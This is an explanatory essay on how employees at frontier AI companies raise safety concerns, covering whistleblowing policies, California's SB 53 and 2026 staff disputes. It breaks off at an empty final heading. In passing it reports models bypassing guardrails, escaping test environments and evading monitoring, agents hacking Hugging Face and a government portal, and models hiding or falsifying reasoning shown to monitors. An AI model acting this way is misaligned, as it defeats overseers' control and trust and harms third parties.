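# How staff at AI developers can raise safety concerns under their own names

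## Who can raise a concern, to whom, and under what name

Someone who works at an AI company can raise a safety concern with colleagues or a manager, report it to the board or a government office, or post about it on social media, and can often choose whether to give their name. That choice affects who believes the concern, who can answer it and what happens to the person who raised it. In 2026 most of the public argument about such concerns involved frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

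*California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, which is its own set of rules for testing and limiting dangerous capabilities in its models. The framework must describe how the company decides that a capability could lead to catastrophe, which the statute defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also describe what the company does about such risks, and how it reviews test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. Most of this work happens inside the company, so staff are usually the first who could notice that a rule isn't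 being followed.

### What staff can see

Staff work with models that nobody else has used. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. California's rules keep much of this information from the public. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. For models in internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, by default every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so customers and journalists cannot request them under that law.

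Staff also know how a test went. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wanted developers to disclose how much time and access outside evaluators get before a release, and whether the company pays them. They warned that without those facts, the public may mistake an evaluation for an assurance of safety. They cited a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about the measures they take against risks. That figure predates the California law and may have improved. Still, someone who reads only the published result can't easily tell a test that found nothing from one that stopped too early to find anything, but the person who ran it can.

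Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Many of the cases were not yet public. The number includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the cases are not known to have caused harm. Few would therefore probably count as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to California within 15 days of discovery. That definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Even affected parties may wait a long time to be told. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services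 Australia, the country's health and social payments agency, that OpenAI's agents had breached a statistics portal the agency runs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security…*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote in October 2026 that "those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else." Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, was addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies. The claim is broadly right about risks before a release but weaker about those that appear afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues point out that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify the harms a technology does in use, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. A single employee also sees only part of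 the company's work and may not know what another team has already checked.

### Name and audience

*Protection of Whistleblowers* (2015), a guide for governments from the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, distinguishes between "confidential" and "anonymous". People often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters in practice.

Everyone who reads a signed concern, which the guide calls "open", knows the author's name. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the author's name but keeps it from others unless the author agrees to release it or the law compels disclosure. In an anonymous report, not even the recipient knows who the author is. The "anonymous sources" in newspaper articles are therefore usually confidential sources, since the reporter knows who they are, can check where they work and can ring them with more questions. The organisers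 of an open letter can similarly offer verified anonymous signatures, by checking that a signatory works at the company and then leaving the name off the published list.

Reporting anonymously gives an employee the strongest protection at first but can put her in a difficult position later. The Council of Europe regards anonymous reports as valuable but hard to protect in law. One reason is that an employee who says her company punished her for a report must first show that she made the report and that the company knew.

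Who receives a concern is a separate question from who knows its author's name. The Council of Europe's leaflet *Protecting Whistleblowers* describes a rough order of audiences. In many cases people tell their employer, in others they go to a regulator, and occasionally they go to the press, campaigners or members of parliament. Inside a large AI company, telling the employer can mean telling colleagues, managers or the board.

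The same message can be signed for one audience and confidential for another. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, accusing his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", his former colleagues discussed it in a group chat. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that one of them wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." In an ordinary staff chat, colleagues can see who wrote such a remark, but the newspaper's readers were not given the name. The table below shows the combinations of audience and identity, with one example wherever recent events or California law provide a clear one.

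| Audience | Signed | Confidential | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Anthropic staff discuss Coxon's resignation in a group chat (The Irish Times) | – | – |
| Managers | AI workers urge their top executives to pause development (The Irish Times) | – | – |
| Board and oversight bodies | Three dismissed researchers write to OpenAI's safety committees (Korbak and colleagues) | – | An employee uses the internal channel that California requires of large developers (AGORA) |
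| Regulator | – | An employee reports to California's Attorney General (AGORA) | – |
| Public | Coxon announces his resignation on social media (The Irish Times) | Employees and others describe unreleased models to a reporter (Mills) | – |

The empty cells are possible, but less common or harder to document. Some examples fit more than one cell. The dismissed researchers addressed their letter to oversight bodies and also posted it on X, so it belongs in the bottom row as well. A report to the Attorney General counts as confidential because the public cannot obtain it, but the statute allows the office to pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. More people may therefore learn the author's name than the author had in mind.

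### Exit, voice and loyalty

Some of the people in these examples stayed and others left. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of how leaving and speaking up are related. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can quit, as customers can switch to another product, which Hirschman calls exit, or they can press for change from within, which he calls voice. He later explained that he had thought of exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty is present, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. Exit also tends to weaken voice, because the people who leave are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty is useful in this account because it delays exit long enough for voice to work.

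The scheme of exit, voice and loyalty fits frontier developers imperfectly. Their best researchers are scarce, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described pay packages reaching hundreds of millions of dollars and correspondingly strong leverage over executives. The possibility that these researchers might leave gives their objections more weight. Several colleagues still at Anthropic also endorsed Coxon's concerns, so his resignation did not leave the company without critics. A junior tester whom the company could replace in a month may not have the same leverage. Rapp (2016), in *Ensuring Effective Military Voice*, applied the same terms to generals who advise civilian leaders, and argued that more room for voice would reduce blind loyalty and thoughts of exit. He argued from experience and offered no measurements. Rapp was a serving major general and published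 the article under his own name in the US Army War College's journal, making it an example of signed professional criticism.

### What a signature gives and what it costs

A signature mainly helps readers, who can weigh the claims against the signer's experience, put questions to the signer and publish a disagreement. Korbak and colleagues began their letter with short accounts of their careers. One had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during its inquiry into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Another had co-led the programme that builds OpenAI's safety cases, and the third had worked on alignment evaluations. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), OpenAI replied in a post on X that its investigation had found a breach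 of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Staff who write about safety under their own names bear the risk themselves. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had all posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They believe the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and they call the official reason a pretext. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) carried both accounts. Outsiders have no good way to tell which is true, because the company holds most of the records that might settle the matter. The dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking up in either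 case.

Many employees of AI developers speak publicly under their own names. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone (The Irish Times quoted all three). These are opinions about the technology as a whole, and they reveal no company secrets. A statement that a particular test of a particular model ran for four days when it should have run for fifteen is much easier to check, and much more likely to contain something the author has promised to keep private.

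The central difficulty with signed concerns is that they expose the author, while the details needed to check them are often ones the employer may keep secret. A signature does let readers judge the author's expertise, ask questions and reply. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. California lets developers black out parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Bommasani and colleagues likewise want specific vulnerabilities handled carefully, with advance notice to those who can fix them. They also think companies could disclose much more than they do with little or no harm to these interests. An employer may therefore treat more information as sensitive than security requires, but the employee is bound by the employer's judgment until someone with authority decides otherwise.

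The difficulty of raising a concern varies between cells of the table, as an invented case illustrates. A tester at a frontier developer is measuring whether a new model can break into computer networks. The company's safety framework calls for fifteen days of testing. On the fourth day, her team lead stops the work with a third of the tasks still to run, and the release date does not change. She believes the evaluation was cut short.

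She might begin by sending a signed note to the manager responsible for the release, with the log, the list of unfinished tasks and the relevant passage of the framework attached. The manager can then ask her whether those tasks were likely to change the result. If another team ran them last month on a nearly identical model, she learns within an hour that she was mistaken, and little harm is done. But the manager may be the person who ordered the cut, and would then know that she objects to it.

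Suppose instead that she sends an anonymous report for the board through the company's internal channel. Under the California statute, she should receive monthly updates on the investigation, and the officers and directors should see the report at least once a quarter. By the time they see it, the model may have been on sale for weeks. She also has to decide whether to quote the log. Only four people have seen it, so her team lead would probably work out who wrote the report. Without it, the directors would learn only that someone thinks a test was rushed, and they would have little evidence to act on.

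Her third option is a signed public post. Readers can see that she tests models for a living, testers at other companies can comment on whether four days is enough, and her employer can reply publicly. But the log, the task list and perhaps the existence of the model are confidential. Publishing them would give the company a reason to fire her that would hold even if she were right about the test. Without them, the company can reply that its testing met its own standards, and nobody outside can tell who is right.

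## Company procedures for reporting a safety concern

Only OpenAI and Anthropic, of the nine AI developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), publish a policy on how staff can report a safety problem. The index is a twice-yearly scorecard from a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. OpenAI's policy is longer and covers more kinds of concern. OpenAI (2026) issued the current version, the Raising Concerns Policy, on 12 January 2026. It separates misconduct from what the company calls "AI Safety Concerns". This distinction matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns.

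### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors should go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The general definition doesn't include former employees, who are mentioned only in an appendix for the European Union. A researcher in California who understands an old test result only after leaving OpenAI would therefore have to rely mainly on the law.

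OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that breaks the law, a regulation or a company policy, or that creates a health and safety risk in the workplace. Its examples include fraud, harassment, bypassing access controls and leaking confidential information to third parties. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. It could be about weak safeguards against a known misuse, a gap in red-teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave), or a failure to comply with OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

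The two categories overlap. Skipping a test that the framework requires is a safety concern, and if the team did it intentionally, it is also misconduct. The person reporting it will often not know whether it was intentional. California law increases the overlap because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and a breach of law counts as misconduct even if unintentional. OpenAI gives no rule for sorting such cases.

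OpenAI expects staff to first raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, during research, launches and policy meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. It invites staff to escalate concerns that discussion has failed to address, but says elsewhere that they can go to the Compliance team "at any time". OpenAI tells staff who disagree with a decision to first ask whether it was made with good intent, on sound reasoning and after meaningful debate. If it was, the company says, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. That is reasonable advice in a company where researchers disagree every day, but a dangerous decision could meet all three conditions.

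OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that accepts anonymous reports. Safety concerns that need more than ordinary discussion go to Compliance, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. OpenAI keeps named reports confidential, sharing the reporter's name only with those who need to know. The company says it cannot access metadata that would identify anonymous reporters, and it can send them questions through the line without learning who they are. The formal channels have no equivalent of a signed concern, because staff raise those in the ordinary discussion that comes first.

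For AI Safety Concerns, OpenAI's policy commits Compliance to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has finished, but it sets no deadlines. For misconduct reports, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. It tells the reporter when it closes the case and explains the outcome as far as privacy and legal obligations allow. If the report was about retaliation, harassment or discrimination, the company may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has punished them for reporting.

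OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action against someone for using the policy, or action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. This includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and a pattern of isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management." A bad review that follows a report is therefore open to dispute, because a manager can describe it as either. The reporter does not have to be right but must act in good faith, which means reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

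Staff may also go to a government body without telling OpenAI first. Outside the EU appendix, the policy offers no similar protection for going to a journalist or a non-profit. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI accused the three researchers dismissed in October 2026 of giving confidential information to "a third-party AI safety organization", outside the company's established procedures. The researchers call the accusation a pretext. If it is accurate, they did something that the policy lists as misconduct, and the policy's protections do not cover disclosures to such an organization. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing.

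### One report through the procedure

Suppose the tester from the earlier example, whose team lead stopped a fifteen-day evaluation on the fourth day, works at OpenAI and brings up the early stop under her own name at the next launch meeting.

She has the best chance of a reasoned answer here, because the people who shortened the test are in the room and can explain why the unfinished tasks would or would not have changed the result. OpenAI expects managers to listen thoughtfully, take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly. It does not require them to give reasons, so a manager who thanks her and moves on to the next item has arguably followed the policy.

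She then writes to Compliance, still under her own name. If she has a message in which the team lead admits knowing about the fifteen-day rule, Compliance may treat the matter as possible misconduct. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. The tester should get an update within 30 days and, eventually, some account of the result. She would learn from it whether someone broke a rule, but might not learn whether four days of testing was enough.

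Without that message, Compliance would more likely treat her report as an AI Safety Concern. It would consult people who know the subject and ask whether the right decision-makers had acted, or were acting, on enough information. Compliance could conclude that shortening the test was a business decision made with the appropriate people involved, and take no further action. It could also pass the concern to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on safety decisions. OpenAI states that none of this is a formal investigation.

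The tester then hears that the review is over. Nobody has to tell her why four days was enough or which of her superiors looked at the question, and the policy gives her no right of appeal. It also doesn't delay a release while Compliance considers a concern, so the model could go on sale before the review ends. Even if the Safety Advisory Group supported her, OpenAI's leadership could override the group. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove this power.

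If she reports anonymously instead, the review is much the same, although the experts can question her only through the Integrity Line. California requires monthly updates for reports made through its statutory anonymous channel, but not for a signed note to a manager. She may therefore have a stronger right to updates than OpenAI's policy gives a colleague who signs her name.

OpenAI says it does not guarantee an answer because people can disagree about safety in good faith, so not every concern will end to the employee's complete satisfaction. This is true, but it is an argument against promising agreement. A company could still promise to give reasons, even if they leave the employee unconvinced. The more practical objection is probably that experts would have to write the replies, and some replies would draw on information the employee is not allowed to see.

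### What changed after 2024

OpenAI (2024) published the earlier, three-page version in October of that year, after a public dispute over its exit agreements. It covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law, regulation or company policy. Concerns about a launch or research plan that involved no misconduct went to the team responsible for the subject, which quite possibly included the people who had made the decision. The policy set no deadlines, and people who gave their names when reporting might receive feedback "on a case-by-case basis".

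The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to report risks, evaluated that version and sent the company its criticisms. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun a revision before the criticisms arrived, so their influence is hard to judge.

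The three critical improvements were the central role of Compliance, the separate category for AI safety, and the deadlines for acknowledging and following up reports. Giving Compliance the central role reduced the part played by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. As the tester's case shows, however, the deadlines are written for misconduct and would not clearly help someone whose concern is about a judgment.

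AIWI also listed the gaps that remain. The policy has no binding language to make its promise against retaliation legally enforceable, and American technology companies usually employ people at will, so they can dismiss staff without giving a reason. It is unclear how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. The policy provides no appeal. Only the EU appendix commits OpenAI to getting a reporter's consent before revealing her identity. The policy does not cover how the company monitors the reporting system or whether it reports on it to the board, the staff or the public. It also omits several duties under the California statute, such as the monthly updates. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may carry these out in practice, but employees would not learn of them from the policy.

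The revision also removed OpenAI's 2024 prohibition on staff trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The 2026 text relies instead on the company's inability to see the metadata, which protects against a technical search but not against a team lead who recognises an attached log. OpenAI also dropped a request that staff not conduct their own review before reporting, so a tester who wants to check her facts first no longer has to wonder whether doing so breaks the policy.

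AIWI advises people at any frontier developer to see a lawyer before escalating a serious concern, and warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and others, in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't by itself show that internal reporting is riskier. Most people report internally first, including three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to its 2021 report, so they would make up most retaliation cases even if the risk were the same for every route. Seeing a lawyer is still sound advice, because a written policy may give an employee fewer rights than it appears to.

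### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explained that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies the company had not made public. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer's conduct. Research partners and organisations that evaluate models can apparently use the channel too.

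Under this arrangement, reports go to someone who knows the framework well and can act on them. But that person is also the executive responsible for applying the framework, and is the first to judge whether the company has breached it. If the tester worked at Anthropic, her complaint about a shortened evaluation would fit the policy as long as the framework required the missing days. A concern that the framework itself allowed too little testing would fit less easily, because nobody would have broken the framework.

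AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The part about regulators is generous, since California had enacted its whistleblower rules less than three months earlier, although they do not require companies to publish their policies. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The Future of Life Institute rated version 3.3, dated 24 March 2026.

Google DeepMind follows the code of conduct of its parent company, Google, which lists channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. In its published answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey for the Winter 2025 edition of the index, Google called its whistleblowing policy public, citing the code, and said that several internal policies also cover the subject. The institute does not count the policy as public because outsiders cannot read the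 internal documents that contain the detail. Google says these documents cover breaches of its safety framework, pressure to suppress concerns, misleading statements about AI capabilities, and safety concerns that involve no breach of policy. Staff can report anonymously, and technical measures protect their identity.

Microsoft is not among the nine rated companies, but the Future of Life Institute cites it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is highly open about its whistleblowing system and publishes yearly statistics. Company-wide figures for a company of that size might not show what happens to a report about an AI model.

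Meta shares its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy with its personnel but not with the public. It told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and substantial dangers to public safety. Employees would be able to report confidentially or anonymously. All reports would ultimately reach an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Technical concerns would therefore reach people who understand them but, as at Anthropic, those people may have made the decisions being reported.

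xAI has published the least of these companies. In the Future of Life Institute survey it said that its non-public policy explicitly covered violations of law, and it did not select any of the options about safety frameworks, pressure on staff or loss of control. It accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender's identity, and it had no deadlines for responding. It did protect reports to a competent regulator. The company did not answer the 2026 survey, so these answers may be out of date.

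Outsiders can also learn little from some of the survey answers. In 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google were asked how independent their whistleblowing functions were. All four chose the most favourable option, which was that the function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's answer with a published policy, which requires the investigator to take the findings to a manager before the outcome is decided. xAI and Google have not published a policy that their answers could be checked against.

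### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's three whistleblowing indicators cover how much of a company's policy outsiders can read, the quality of the policy, and the company's culture and track record. For policy quality, the institute scores 29 items from 0 to 10, groups them under five headings and averages the results. An item scores zero if the institute found no information about it. Most of the items come from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the institute added some on AI safety.

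| Policy quality, July 2026 (out of 10) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

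Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, especially as the institute rated Anthropic and OpenAI on their published policies and Google on its survey answers. In the 2025 survey, all three companies had said that they broadly protect disclosures to outside parties, including journalists, when internal channels fail. But on the item about protecting staff who go to the media after other channels have failed, Google scored 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. A company can apparently score higher by describing its policy in a survey than by publishing it. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

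Some scores also seem inconsistent with the documents. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, which its policy expressly offers. It received 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI found no separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders in the same policy. The quality scores help identify subjects a policy leaves out, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies whose totals differ by a few tenths of a point.

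In July the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to dedicated outside safety bodies and regulators. Anthropic and Google both scored 10. For reports to regulators, the zero is too harsh, because OpenAI's policy plainly allows staff to contact them. But the policy doesn't protect reports to an outside safety organisation, and the score looks more significant after the October dismissals because OpenAI is said to have accused its researchers of sending information to one. Nobody has tested whether Anthropic or Google would honour their commitments in a similar case.

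The track-record indicator is a closer measure of how companies behave. The institute collects reported cases, exit agreements, leaks and statements by leaders, and a panel of experts considers this evidence when grading each company's overall governance. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. These grades reflect matters such as legal structure as well as whistleblowing. The institute described Meta's policy scores as reasonable but said the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams. For Google, the evidence included an engineer's claim before a British employment tribunal that the company had dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work. Google disputes his account.

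Public cases are an incomplete guide to a company's culture because they leave out concerns that were resolved quietly and concerns that employees were too frightened to raise. The institute found no publicly known retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025, which is consistent with good practice but could also mean that nobody has spoken about a bad experience. The evidence for all the companies ends on 3 June 2026, four months before the OpenAI dismissals.

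AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, rates only how open companies are about their reporting systems, using three levels. At Level 0 a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how satisfied the reporters were. OpenAI and Anthropic have reached Level 1, and none of the developers has reached Level 2. AIWI points out that a company could score well even if its policy is poor or its published figures show retaliation.

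### Whether staff know and trust the procedures

Employees cannot use a reporting policy they do not know about, and limited evidence suggests that this is a common problem at AI companies. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers and reported that a large share of them did not know or understand their company's internal system. It does not say how many people it interviewed or break down the results by company. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may also be more suspicious of their employers than their colleagues are.

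The individual comments still suggest what might discourage someone from reporting. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on the reporting process. If so, just learning how to report would have drawn attention to the employee. A ban on retaliation does little to ease this kind of fear, because an employee who gets less interesting work six months later would struggle to prove it was retaliation.

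Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymised staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It found no published measures of effectiveness at any of the nine companies, and AIWI found no AI company that published evidence on whether its training worked. Of the nine, only Meta scored any points from the institute for training staff to use the system. The others may train staff without having said so, since the institute gives zero for missing information.

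Readers could also learn something from the number of reports, although it is easy to misread. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines and to face fewer material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and most of those reports presumably concerned ordinary misconduct, but it suggests that a high number of reports is not in itself a bad sign. If a developer announced zero safety reports in a year, it might have had no problems, or its staff might not have trusted the channel.

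### Why companies keep policies and results private

In July 2025, AIWI began its campaign to have companies publish their policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. AIWI mainly argues that outsiders cannot check a system they cannot read about, and that private policies can hide restrictive terms. It adds that the documents describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. Companies in other industries publish theirs, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. An evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed Google among the bottom three, despite its good score in the Future of Life Institute's index.

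The companies have offered few reasons for refusing to publish. When the Future of Life Institute asked Meta why its policy was private, Meta replied that all its personnel had access to the policy and that the code of conduct summarised it. Employees might therefore not need it published, but Meta did not say what harm publication would do. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had given no reason. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered questions about publishing for Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Koch, who helps lead AIWI, told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

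A company could give reasons for not publishing its internal documents. Lawyers would have to review them first, and critics might seize on an ambiguous sentence. Transformer mentions a larger worry among executives, that encouraging whistleblowers could make a company unmanageable or seem to license the release of trade secrets. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It cited its technology's implications for national security and said that confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. That is a good reason to keep the contents of many reports secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of reports or the share in which the company changed its decision.

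Publishing the outcomes of reports, unlike publishing policies, could identify the people involved. If a safety team of thirty people made two reports in a year, publishing what happened to each could reveal both the reporters and the people they complained about. Publishing totals over several years would reduce this risk, as would giving the details to the board or an outside reviewer and only a summary to the public. Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. AIWI called it the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system. Anthropic also informally shared some information on how much staff use the channel during a review of its safety framework with METR, but it has not committed to publishing such figures regularly.

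## Open disagreement inside the companies

An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can, without filing a report, object in a chat channel, ask a question at an all-hands meeting, send a memo to executives or the board, or criticise a draft risk assessment in writing. Many disagreements probably go no further. People normally use these channels under their own names, but the audience and the written record vary by channel.

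| Channel | Who sees the author's name | Does a record survive? | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chat channel | Everyone in the channel | Usually, for as long as the company keeps messages | No |
| Private group chat | Its members | Only if members keep the messages | No |
| All-hands meeting | Everyone who attends | Only if someone records it or takes notes | No, but the whole staff notices an evasion |
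| Memo to executives or the board | The recipients, and anyone they forward it to | Yes | No |
| Written review of a risk assessment | The authors of the assessment and often the executives who approve it | Yes, and the company may publish it | It depends on the company; Anthropic's executives must receive the feedback but need not reply |

### The discussions of September 2026

Staff were discussing the pace of AI development before it made headlines in September. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do. Nine people described these conversations to The New York Times, whose article The Irish Times republished. Many of the employees agreed that companies were building AI too quickly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the discussion spread through office messaging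 channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat.

Employers can usually search their own messaging systems, so managers may read messages in office channels they never joined. An encrypted chat keeps managers out and can include people from rival companies, but it may not include anyone with the authority to change a decision. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the private AI safety chats they were in.

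Six people said that other AI workers were urging senior executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. The article doesn't name these workers or describe any individual replies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to his staff as a group at an employee meeting that week. According to two people who attended, he said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. This was a substantive answer, but it would not have satisfied an employee who wanted OpenAI to slow down alone. The companies had reason to want others to join them, because Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models. The companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed a pause among themselves, which is a difficulty for Altman's proposal too.

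On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him. The timing suggests that pressure from staff or the public had some effect. But Amodei had called for regulation of AI the year before, and outsiders cannot tell how much the internal appeals contributed.

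### The dispute over unreleased models

By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and whether to train new models at all. Mills reported in Axios that the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of them hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, but others doubted it and wanted training to stop. Several employees felt that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

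OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work. The point about internal models is a good objection to keeping the models in-house, because the models that hacked Hugging Face were unreleased. It is a weaker answer to employees who want to stop training, although Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

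Both accounts rest largely on unnamed sources. Readers can't tell how senior these people are, whether they work on the models they describe, or whether they had lost an argument at work and hoped to reopen it in the press. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees across several large companies, and some of Mills's sources worked outside Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither article can show what most of the staff believe. The general picture is still credible, because several employees expressed similar fears under their own names in September and neither company denied in its published reply that the debates were taking place.

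### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

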